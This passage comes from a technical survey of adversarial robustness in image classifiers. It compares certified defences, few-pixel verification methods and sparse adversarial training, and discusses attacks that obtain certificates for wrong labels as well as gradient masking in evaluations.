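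A real classifier can also have a certificate for a wrong answer, even when nobody has attacked it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report that smoothing certified 70.06% of ImageNet pictures at an l2 radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly labeled. One certificate in five therefore belonged to a wrong answer. Some of these mistakes may be mild, given how much ImageNet's classes overlap, but the certificate doesn't show which ones.

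Certified accuracy, the usual benchmark score, counts only certificates for correct predictions, which researchers can identify because they know the true labels. In use, nobody knows the true label, so the user sees a prediction and a radius but can't tell whether the certificate is for a wrong prediction.

### Certifying an image that is already altered

A classifier in use receives only the final image, which may be an original or an altered copy, and computes the certificate around that image. The certificate still protects against a limited attacker, because if the attacker moved the image by less than the certified radius, the original lies inside the certified region and would have received the same answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use of a certificate as trusting the answer if the certificate covers every change the attacker is able to make, and abstaining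 otherwise.

An attacker who moves the image beyond the certified radius can push it deep into the region of a wrong class, where the altered image gets a valid certificate of its own. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) demonstrated this with the Shadow Attack. The attack sets no limit on the perturbation's norm but penalises three features that would make it conspicuous: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large average changes in any colour, and different changes in red, green and blue. The results look like soft shadows or changes in lighting. To obtain a certificate as well as a wrong answer, the attack minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image.

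When the smoothed classifier didn't abstain, the Shadow Attack always succeeded if it could change the three colours separately. A version limited to grey perturbations succeeded 98.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues write that altered images had larger radii on average, but their ImageNet results support this only at the lowest noise level. On ImageNet with noise of 0.5, the altered images averaged 0.38 and the natural ones 0.61. The ImageNet attack tried only ten wrong classes per image, which may have reduced the radii.

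They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks certified by CROWN-IBP, a refinement of interval bound propagation. Averaged over eight larger networks with a certified radius of 8/255, 28.8% of natural images received a correct label with a certificate. After the attack, 32.7% of images received a wrong label with a certificate. So if a user can't rule out such an attack, a certificate from one of these networks is poor evidence that the label is right.

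The Shadow Attack needs large perturbations. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, wanted smaller ones. Their attack, GhostCert, works as follows:

1. Map the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier.
2. Divide the picture into objects and surfaces with a segmentation program, and choose the segments that best match the map.
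3. Change only those segments, following the gradient averaged over noisy copies, within a total l2 budget of 2 to 10.

The tests of GhostCert used 100 correctly certified ImageNet pictures for each defence and noise level. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks with noise of 0.25, GhostCert caused nearly all of them to be misclassified, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded more than 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. The strongest defence was DensePure, which removes the noise before classifying. GhostCert's success against it ranged from about 30% to 100%, depending largely on the budget.

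In one example, a perturbation of length 4 gave the altered picture a certified radius of 1.23, while the original had a radius of only 0.40. The Shadow Attack needed a perturbation of length 13.28 on the same picture and achieved a radius of 1.14. Apart from rare sampling errors, the perturbation must always be longer than the altered picture's certified radius. If it were shorter, the original would lie inside the certified region, and the classifier would give it the same wrong label.

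A length of 4 is still small for a photograph. In a 224 by 224 picture, it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.6 steps out of 255, though GhostCert concentrates the change in a few segments. When Vo and colleagues asked people which of two altered pictures looked more natural, people chose GhostCert's over the Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time. This comparison doesn't show that viewers would overlook either attack's changes. Both attacks alter whole areas of the picture, so we can infer little from them about how easily a few-pixel attack could obtain a certificate.

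### Can a certificate help an attacker?

An attacker can also use a certified radius to narrow the search for adversarial examples. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does this. While the classifier's answer is still correct, each step moves the image just beyond the certified region, since no adversarial example lies inside it. Once the answer changes, the attack uses the certificate around the altered image to move back towards the original. Every point within that new radius gets the same wrong answer, so the attack can shrink the perturbation without losing the misclassification.

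On a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with noise of 0.5, the new attack's successful perturbations had a median length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, and the success rates were 91% and 92%. On ImageNet the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of pictures, compared with 82% for projected gradient descent. Because these medians include only successes, they favour an attack that fails on the harder pictures. Comparing the attacks picture by picture is fairer, and by that measure the new attack found the smallest perturbation for 84% of the ImageNet pictures it was credited with attacking successfully.

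The successful perturbations always lay outside the certified region around the original image, so no certificate was false. On CIFAR-10, the median perturbation was 56% longer than the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the noise level and the class probabilities can calculate the radius even if it is hidden. This advice makes sense for a service that faces black-box attackers. But a white-box attacker, the kind that Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, can run the certification procedure themselves, so secrecy gives no protection against them. Secrecy also prevents users from checking the guarantee.

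### How should a certified claim be worded?

The theorems behind certificates hold under all of these attacks. Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificate on an altered image "still technically correct", and Vo and colleagues agree. But the attacks show that a certified answer can be wrong and that a certified image may have been altered. In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues blame the presentation of certificates for leading people to assume otherwise, since it uses words like "guarantee" and "certified defence". They go too far when they argue that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. If a user has good reason to believe that an attacker can't make a change larger than a certain l2 length, a certificate for that length proves that the attacker didn't change the answer. However, real attackers are rarely limited in this way.

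A careful claim gives the norm, the radius, the dataset, the share of inputs certified and the probability of error. Stated this way, Sun and colleagues' result is that, for 8.83% of CIFAR-10 test images, the smoothed classifier gives the correct label and keeps it under every l2 change smaller than 1.75, with at most a 0.1% chance of error per certificate. A careful claim also gives the scale of the colour values, because a radius of 1.75 is a much smaller change on a scale of 0 to 255 than on a scale of 0 to 1. Adding that the radius covers a full change to one pixel, but not to two, would help readers who don't think in Euclidean lengths.

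A reported share of certified inputs should make clear whether it includes misclassified ones. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, 70% of inputs were certified, but only 56% were both certified and correctly classified, for the same classifier at the same radius. Either figure should be reported with the accuracy on unaltered images, since heavy noise can increase the certified radius while causing many more mistakes on those images.

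Error probabilities can also mean different things, so a percentage alone does not fully describe a certificate's reliability. The 0.1% in standard smoothing applies to each input separately. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a certificate that needs one run of the network instead of 1,950, but its 5% limit is an average over future inputs. The certificate may approve up to 5% of inputs even though an attack has changed their answer, and these errors could fall mostly on one class.

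Finally, the theorem describes an ideal classifier, and the software that implements it can have faults the theorem doesn't cover. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can break a certified guarantee. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025) reported a simpler fault in a published Lipschitz certifier. If all the class scores were equal, the program certified the answer at any radius, although it should have refused to certify a tie. An attacker with white-box access could search for an input that produced such a tie, and the search succeeded on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images.

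## Can robustness to few-pixel changes be proved?

Robustness can be proved for changes to a small number of pixels. One way is to build a classifier that votes over copies of the image with most of the pixels hidden. This gives certificates for roughly 7 to 16 pixels and works even on ImageNet. The other way is to take an ordinary network and check every possible set of pixels. This has worked only for small networks and at most six pixels, but given enough time, it ends with either a proof or an adversarial example.

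### Voting with most of the image hidden

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, make many copies of an image. In each copy they keep $k$ randomly chosen pixels and blank out the rest. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If an attacker changes only a few pixels, most copies contain none of the changed pixels.

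Suppose the image has $d$ pixels and the attacker changes $\rho$ of them. A copy that keeps none of the changed pixels is the same whether it comes from the original or the altered image, so the network gives it the same label. The attacker can influence only the other copies, and their share is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ pixels from the unchanged ones, divided by the number of ways to choose $k$ from all of them. In the worst case, every affected copy switches from the winning class to the same rival. The winner's share $p$ of the vote then falls by $\Delta$, so it still has a majority if

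$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 and the attacker changes eight, the chance that a copy contains none of the eight is

$$\frac{739}{784} \times \frac{738}{783} \times \cdots \times \frac{732}{777} \approx 0.62.$$

About 38% of copies are affected, so the winning class needs about 88% of the vote for a certificate. With 12 changed pixels, 51% of copies are affected, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

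Levine and Feizi estimate $p$ by sampling, as in Gaussian smoothing. They use 1,000 copies to pick the winner and 10,000 more to compute a lower bound on its share. This bound must satisfy the condition above. They allow a 5% chance of error instead of the usual 0.1%, but the median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same when they used 100,000 copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of error.

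The network also has to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi store each grey value $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and a hidden pixel as $(0, 0)$, which matches no real shade. A rival method from the same year replaced the dropped pixels with random values, so its network couldn't distinguish them from genuine pixels. That method's median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for ablation.

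### What the certificates cost

The median certificate is the largest number of pixels for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Median certificate | Accuracy on unaltered images | Ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 8 pixels | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 7 pixels | 78.3% | 93.0% |
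| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 4 pixels | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 16 pixels | 61.0% | 76.2% |

Keeping more pixels makes the copies easier to classify, but a changed pixel then appears in more of them. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels instead of 45 raises accuracy to 98.75% but halves the median certificate to 4.

The ImageNet median is low mainly because misclassified pictures count as failures. Among the 61% of pictures that the classifier gets right, the median is 33 pixels, and the formula allows no more than 34 when each copy keeps 1,000. To certify 33 pixels, the correct class needs more than 98.5% of the vote. So on half of these pictures, nearly every copy still got the right label with 98% of the picture hidden. (The sample was only 400 pictures.)

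These certificates don't cover faint changes to the whole picture. An l-infinity attack can alter every pixel, so it affects every copy and $\Delta$ is 1.

### Sharper bounds and top-k predictions

The majority condition allows for the possibility that every vote against the winner goes to a single rival. If the program also estimates an upper bound $q$ on the runner-up's share, the condition becomes

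$$p - q > 2\Delta,$$

because the winner can lose $\Delta$ and the runner-up can gain it. With 45 pixels kept on MNIST, a winner with 80% of the vote gets a certificate for six pixels under the majority condition. If the runner-up has only 2%, the second condition extends the certificate to eight.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* that certifying more pixels from these vote shares requires knowing more about the network. Their refinement of the formula made a negligible difference for the top prediction, but estimating each class's share separately raised the proportion of images with a correct, certified answer at five changed pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

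They also certify that the correct class stays among the top $k$ answers, where $k$ now counts answers instead of pixels. This is easier to guarantee, because an attacker has to lift several rivals above the correct class and must divide the affected votes among them. Suppose the correct class has 50% of the vote and its three closest rivals have 20%, 15% and 15%. The correct class stays first if the attacker affects less than 15% of copies, and it stays in the top three if the attacker affects less than 25%. With 50 pixels kept in each copy of a CIFAR-10 image, first place is guaranteed against up to three changed pixels, and a place in the top three against up to five.

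At five pixels, the top-three guarantee held for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images. The guarantee is weak for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, but reasonable for ImageNet, which has 1,000.

In the same tests, Gaussian smoothing's l2 certificates guaranteed robustness to every one-pixel change for 11.8% of CIFAR-10 images and to every four-pixel change for none. Ablation did so for 74.6% of images at one pixel and 66.0% at four. At five pixels it certified 63.6%, which is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack, apart from sampling error. That is still higher than the 45.2% accuracy that Gowal's norm-robust network kept under five-pixel attacks.

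### Certificates without random sampling

Random copies overlap, so one changed pixel can appear in many of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by dividing the pixels into separate groups, training one network on each group, and having the networks vote. Changing one pixel can change at most one vote, and a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up shrinks the winner's lead by two. The number of pixels the certificate covers is therefore half the lead, rounded down. If 40 networks vote "cat" and 13 vote "dog", the lead is 27 and the certificate covers 13 pixels, because 13 switched votes would still leave "cat" ahead by 27 to 26.

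This guarantee has no sampling error. It also covers tampering with the training data, even if the attacker alters the same few pixels in every training image, because those pixels reach only a few of the networks. Certification is up to 3,000 times faster than with ablation, which may need 100,000 runs per image.

The drawback is that each network receives only a small part of the image. A certificate for 13 pixels requires a lead of at least 26 votes, and so at least 26 networks. On CIFAR-10, that leaves an average of at most 39 pixels per network. Hammoudeh and Lowd add a second round in which every network votes between the two leading classes, so that networks that first voted for another class also count.

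Box-NN, a 2024 classifier by Pal and colleagues, certifies robustness without voting. It stores "boxes", each with a class label and an allowed range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their allowed ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. The margin is the difference between that distance and the distance to the nearest box of another class. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most one, so an attacker must alter at least half as many pixels as the margin to change the label. If the two distances are 10 and 37, the margin is 27, and the certificate covers changes to up to 13 pixels.

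The table compares the largest reported medians. The figures for Jia and colleagues' version of ablation come from Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison.

| Method | Sampling error? | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | Yes | 8 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | Yes | 10 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Pixel groups, Hammoudeh and Lowd | No | 12 pixels | 13 pixels |
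| Box-NN, Pal and colleagues | No | 13 pixels | No result |

Box-NN has the best median on MNIST, but other methods certify more images for small numbers of changed pixels. Pal and colleagues say the boxes are hard to learn on more complicated data. They report results only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN's median was 22 pixels, compared with 16 for ablation.

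### Checking every set of pixels

All these methods need a classifier built for the purpose. To certify an ordinary network, a verifier can pick a set of pixels, let each take any value from black to white, hold the rest fixed, and bound the class scores. One check then covers every possible colouring of those pixels. The difficulty is the number of sets. For four pixels of an MNIST digit, it is

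$$\binom{784}{4} = \frac{784 \times 783 \times 782 \times 781}{24} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{10}.$$

There are about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels and $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ sets of six. At 16 milliseconds per set, checking the four-pixel sets alone would take one graphics processor about eight years.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that checks many sets of pixels at once. If a network keeps its answer while 34 pixels vary freely, it also keeps its answer when only the pixels in any one of the 46,376 four-pixel sets inside those 34 vary. The verifier therefore needs a covering design, a collection of larger blocks such that every four-pixel set lies inside at least one block. The Fano plane is a small, well-known covering design with seven points and seven blocks of three, in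 which each of the 21 pairs of points lies in a block.

Very efficient coverings exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 is not one of them. Shapira and colleagues start from a covering of more points, match 784 of them at random to the pixels, and delete the rest from every block. Every set of four remaining points still lies in some block, but the blocks now differ in size. For one MNIST image, this gave 292,561 blocks with an average of 34 pixels each. A covering with exactly 34 pixels in every block would need at least 336,846 blocks. Blocks of uneven size can cover every set with fewer blocks because a large block covers disproportionately many sets.

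Their program, CoVerD, handled that image as follows:

1. It tested random blocks of many sizes to see how often a fast verifier succeeded. The verifier proved 94% of the blocks with 34 pixels but only 66% of those with 41.
2. It chose the covering with the shortest predicted running time. Another covering had fewer than half as many blocks, with an average of 41 pixels, but too many of them would have failed.
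3. It checked the blocks one by one. When a check failed, it covered that block with smaller blocks and checked those.
4. If a block of only four pixels had failed, it would have used a slower, exact solver, which either proves the block safe or finds an adversarial example.

The program did not reach the fourth step. It took 659,326 checks and 23 minutes on eight graphics processors to prove that no change to four pixels could alter the network's answer. On images that turned out to be robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times faster than its predecessor, Calzone, for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five.

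### Bounds over the convex hull

CoVerD wastes computation because it lets all 34 pixels in a block change, when the attacker may change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, removed much of this waste. Fast verifiers work with convex sets, but the set of few-pixel changes isn't convex. The natural replacement is its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

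For a greyscale image, each pixel's change can be measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. A pixel that starts at 0.2 has a fraction of one half if it rises to 0.6, halfway to white, or falls to 0.1, halfway to black. The hull of all $t$-pixel changes contains exactly the images with valid pixel values whose fractions add up to at most $t$. With $t = 2$, it includes images in which two pixels have moved all the way to black or white and images in which four have moved halfway. For colour images, a pixel's fraction is the largest of the fractions for its three colour values.

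The verifier bounds each unit in the network by a weighted sum of the pixels. A weighted sum has the same maximum and minimum over the hull as over the original few-pixel set, so using the hull adds no error at this step. The verifier can also compute the minimum easily by finding how much each pixel could lower the sum and subtracting the $t$ largest amounts.

In an example from the paper, a unit has the value 3.95, and three pixels could lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three may change, the lower bound is −12. If only two may change, it is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. The difference grows with the size of the block. If 100 pixels could each lower a value by 0.1, changing all of them would lower it by 10, compared with 0.4 for changing four.

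The limit on the sum of fractions must be combined with the valid range for each pixel. On its own, it lets a single pixel move twice as far as it can, giving a bound of 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, which is worse than the bound from letting all three pixels change. In images with many pixels, the set without the range limits has almost the same volume as the hull, but a few sharp corners outside the valid range are enough to make the bound much looser.

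The hull can't replace the coverings. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied the new bounds to whole images, allowing any one pixel to change, they proved robustness for 94 of 97 robust images on one MNIST network. They proved it for none on the largest MNIST network or on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Errors also remain because the verifier approximates the network's rectified linear units with straight lines.

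Inside CoVerD's blocks, however, the new bounds work well because they let the verifier prove robustness for larger blocks, so it needs fewer of them. On the hardest tests for each network, this made verification of robust images 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The gain was smallest on the largest network. These ratios exclude six images that the new version finished but the old version failed to finish within five hours in any of three runs.

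### What exact verification can handle

The next table gives results from one of the three runs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen took the first ten test images for each network and skipped any that the network misclassified. They used eight graphics processors.

| Network | Pixels changed | Images proved robust | Images with an adversarial example | Minutes per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six layers of up to 200 units | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3–74 |
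| MNIST, small convolutional | 5 | 8 | 1 | 1–128 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3–194 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2–62 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 3 | 9 | 0 | 11–216 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4–31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2–41 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 3 | 5 | 4 | 26–158 |

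Only one of the 72 images, from Fashion-MNIST, remained undecided after five hours. But all these networks are far smaller than the ResNets in the attack experiments, and the CIFAR-10 result covers only three pixels.

Exact verification can also measure how common one-pixel weaknesses are, which attacks alone can't do because their results depend on how well they search. Using Calzone's results, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that 61 of 70 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images were robust to every one-pixel change and the other nine (13%) were vulnerable. For the five MNIST networks, the vulnerable share was between 1% and 5%. These networks are small, so the rates may not hold for larger ones.

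### Which guarantee is more useful?

Randomized ablation works with networks of any size but, as with Gaussian smoothing, its guarantee applies to the vote, not to an ordinary network already in use. Switching to the vote lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Pixel groups and Box-NN remove the sampling error but still require a specially built classifier.

Exact verification does not change the network or its accuracy. When it fails to prove an image robust, it produces an adversarial example unless time runs out, whereas a missing certificate does not show whether one exists. For now, exact verification suits small networks when minutes or hours per image are acceptable. Of these methods, only ablation has reported results on photographs at ImageNet's resolution.

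### Does a pixel count cover the border?

A certificate for a given number of pixels holds wherever those pixels are, so it also covers patches, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out. A certificate for 13 pixels covers any 3-by-3 patch, but not a 4-by-4 one. It also covers the recolouring of up to 13 pixels of the image border.

The median certificates, which are 13 pixels on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, are far too small to cover a whole frame. On a picture $n$ pixels wide and high, a frame of width $w$ contains $4w(n-w)$ pixels. Even a frame one pixel wide contains 108 pixels on MNIST, 124 on CIFAR-10 and 892 on ImageNet.

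Choosing different settings won't close the gap. Certifying robustness to 124 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 requires more than half of the copies to contain none of them, so each copy could keep at most five of the 1,024 pixels. Levine and Feizi's classifier was only 32% accurate even on MNIST when each copy kept five pixels. For a one-pixel frame on ImageNet, each copy could keep at most 38 of the 50,176 pixels.

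A guarantee designed for frames could be much easier to obtain, because the attacker can't choose where the changes go, which leaves only one set of pixels to check instead of trillions. A verifier could let all 108 border pixels of an MNIST digit vary freely and hold the rest fixed, although none of these papers tried this. Robustness is trivial to prove for a classifier that first crops away the outermost $w$ rows and columns, because recolouring those pixels can't change its answer.

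## What protects a classifier against few-pixel changes?

Training a network on few-pixel attacks protects it against them far better than training on norm-bounded attacks does, but the best-known scores overstate this protection. Filters can remove isolated pixels, and a recent detector can identify batches that contain many adversarial images. None of these defences has a proof of robustness, so the evidence for each is only as strong as the attacks used to test it.

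### Training on few-pixel attacks

Zhong and Liu built their sparse-PGD attack into adversarial training, in two versions called sAT and sTRADES. Training on CIFAR-10 works like this:

1. For each batch of 128 images, choose at random whether the attack will use the projected or the unprojected gradient.
2. Run the attack for up to 20 steps with a budget of 120 pixels, and stop early on any image that the network already misclassifies.
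3. Update the weights. sAT uses only the altered images. sTRADES also uses the originals, and penalises any difference between the network's probabilities for an altered image and for its original.

The 120-pixel budget is six times the 20 pixels the attacker may change in the test. Twenty steps are too few to find the best 20 pixels, but a larger set is more likely to include them.

Training a network against one few-pixel attack may not protect it against others. When Zhong and Liu used sTRADES to train a network against the older PGD0 attack, it had 61.1% robust accuracy against PGD0 but 4.5% against the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble.

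On unaltered images, the sAT network was 84.5% accurate and the sTRADES network 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18. With 20 pixels changed, their accuracy against the ensemble was 36.2% and 61.7%. GRS, the gradient-guided random search of November 2026, lowered these figures to 34.8% and 58.0%. Gowal's l-infinity network, which has the same architecture, was 4.6% accurate against GRS. Zhong and Liu's main experiments test the two networks only against sparse attacks, so they don't show how well either resists faint changes to every pixel.

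### When gradients mislead the attack

These two networks are a clear case of gradient masking. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly after different 20-pixel attacks:

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Projected sparse-PGD | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Unprojected sparse-PGD | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
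| PGD0 | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Sparse-RS (random search) | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |

An evaluator who ran only projected sparse-PGD would have measured the sAT network's robust accuracy at more than twice its value under GRS. Adding the other three attacks in the upper rows would barely have lowered that estimate, because they depend on the same misleading gradients. Random search uses much less information about the network, yet it caused errors on many more images. When an attack that ignores the gradient beats several that follow it, gradient masking is the likely reason.

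Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the shape of the allowed set. After each gradient step, the attack has to cut its changes back to a limited number of pixels, which can take it far from the gradient direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because projected sparse-PGD has the same restriction on the four networks trained against l2 changes and beats random search on all of them.

Training against sparse-PGD probably contributes, because a network can lower its loss either by becoming robust or by developing gradients that lead sparse-PGD to harmless pixels. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between the two. The reversed pixel rankings on both networks fit this explanation, and the colours chosen using the gradient were no better than random ones.

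GRS uses these poor gradients to propose changes, yet it beat random search by 3.4 points on the sTRADES network. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the gradient from their search. The paper leaves open why such a gradient should help, since none of its measurements of single changes explains it.

### Patches within the pixel budget

Even 58.0% is probably too high an estimate of the sTRADES network's robust accuracy at 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu also attacked the network with two 3-by-3 patches, which the attacker could place anywhere and fill with any colours, and its robust accuracy was only 46.7%. Two such patches contain at most 18 pixels, so each of these attacks is also a permitted 20-pixel attack. The true figure therefore can't be above about 47%.

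The difference is much larger on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. A network trained with sAT kept 61.2% against changes to 200 free pixels, but 10.0% against two 10-by-10 patches, which contain at most 200 pixels. (In both comparisons, the two tests report the same accuracy on unaltered images, so they appear to concern the same network.)

Zhong and Liu present the patch results as a weakness against kinds of perturbation that the network wasn't trained on. The results are also evidence that the free-pixel attacks missed many adversarial examples, which may be because they had far more combinations to search. A 3-by-3 patch has 900 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, so there are about 400,000 pairs of positions, a tiny fraction of the number of ways to choose 20 free pixels. The patch attack also used much smaller steps. An evaluator can therefore tighten a few-pixel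 result by also testing patches that fit within the pixel budget.

Training a network on patch attacks makes it more robust to them. In the CIFAR-10 test, a network trained on 3-by-3 patches kept 72.3% accuracy. A network trained on 5-by-5 patches kept 55.9% against a single patch of that size, compared with 26.7% for the sTRADES network.

### Making the training faster

Running 20 attack steps for every update is slow, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried sAT with a single attack step. The resulting network had 0.0% robust accuracy against the ensemble. It correctly classified 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack but only 77.5% of unaltered images, because it had learned to use the attack's traces as a clue to the right answer. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

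It also occurs in l-infinity training, where the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size and weaker versions of the same change can fool the network. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by scaling the one-step perturbations down to between 10% and 80% of their strength, and the network still classified at least 69% of the images correctly. The one-step attack was instead choosing the wrong pixels, so the usual remedies, which adjust the size of the change, helped little.

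Few-pixel training is also unstable because the worst set of pixels can change abruptly. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights before and after an update, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the worst perturbations of one image for each. Zhong and colleagues show that the gradient of the adversarial loss $L$ with respect to the weights satisfies

$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| \le a\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + b\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + c,$$

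where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on how sharply the network's scores respond to its weights and inputs. A small update makes the first term small, but the second can stay large. Two perturbations within an l-infinity limit of 8/255 are at most 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance. Two that each recolour a different set of 120 pixels can be 26.8 apart. This is only an upper limit on the jump, but measurements of the loss point the same way. Even with a budget of one pixel, it curved more sharply than in l1, l2 or l-infinity training.

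The remedy, called Fast-LS-l0, smooths the loss. It starts from a one-step version of sTRADES and adds random noise to the training images. It also replaces each hard label, such as "cat", with a softer one based on a running average of the network's earlier predictions. The soft labels matter most. With one-step sAT, they raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, while including the loss on unaltered images raised it only to 2.6%.

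| Training | Attack steps | Time | No attack | Projected sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 75.9% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 84.6% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 74.1% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-l0 slightly exceeds the robust accuracy of the original sTRADES in less than a sixth of the training time, but its accuracy on unaltered images is seven points lower. On ImageNet-100, it cut training time from 359 hours to 44.

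The table also suggests that smoothing reduces gradient masking. More images withstood projected sparse-PGD than random search on both networks, but the gap was 23 percentage points for sTRADES and only about two for Fast-LS-l0. This makes the 63.0% figure somewhat more credible. However, the November 2026 tests of GRS didn't include Fast-LS-l0, and patches within the budget might lower its score as they did for sTRADES.

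### Training against several norms

A network trained on one kind of attack is often weak against another, so in 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on several kinds at once. Both run every attack on each training image. The "max" scheme then trains on whichever altered version gives the largest loss, while the "average" scheme trains on all of them. If three attacks produce losses of 0.5, 2.0 and 1.1, the max scheme uses only the 2.0, and the average scheme uses the mean, 1.2.

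Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may not be robust to either kind.

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, networks trained to resist several kinds of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for each kind alone. This trade-off is moderate, far from the complete conflict in their theorem about artificial data. They also let the attacker divide a budget between two kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, mixing l1 and l-infinity changes was only slightly more effective than choosing the better of the two for each image. Mixing l-infinity changes with rotations and shifts was more effective.

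On MNIST, a network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks seemed to resist all three until Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 52%. The network had learned to resist l-infinity changes in a way that masked its gradients for the other norms.

Rounding pixel values can hide a network's weakness from gradient attacks. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a network can resist small l-infinity changes by treating values below 0.5 as black and values above it as white. Raising a black pixel to 0.3 then has no effect. The slope at a black pixel is zero, so the gradient doesn't reveal that raising the pixel to 1 would make the network treat it as white, but an attack that tries a white pixel directly can find this. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that training on strong gradient attacks can itself cause such masking, contrary to what researchers had believed,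 and suggested training on slower gradient-free attacks.

Later training on several norms has brought modest gains against the attacks covered here. Croce and Hein found in 2021 that networks trained this way withstood one-pixel frames only slightly better than the best single-norm network. Neither they nor Tramèr and Boneh trained on the most relevant attack, which changes a limited number of pixels to any colour. Of the norms they used, l1 is the closest to that attack, and training on it helps somewhat. In Zhong and Liu's 20-pixel tests, two networks trained only on l1 attacks kept about 17% accuracy, more than any l2 or l-infinity network but far less than sTRADES.

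### Filtering and pixel repair

A median filter can remove a single odd pixel before the classifier receives the picture. It replaces each pixel's value with the middle value in a small window around it. If a white dot of value 1 has eight neighbours between 0.40 and 0.48, the middle of the nine values lies in the neighbours' range, so the dot disappears.

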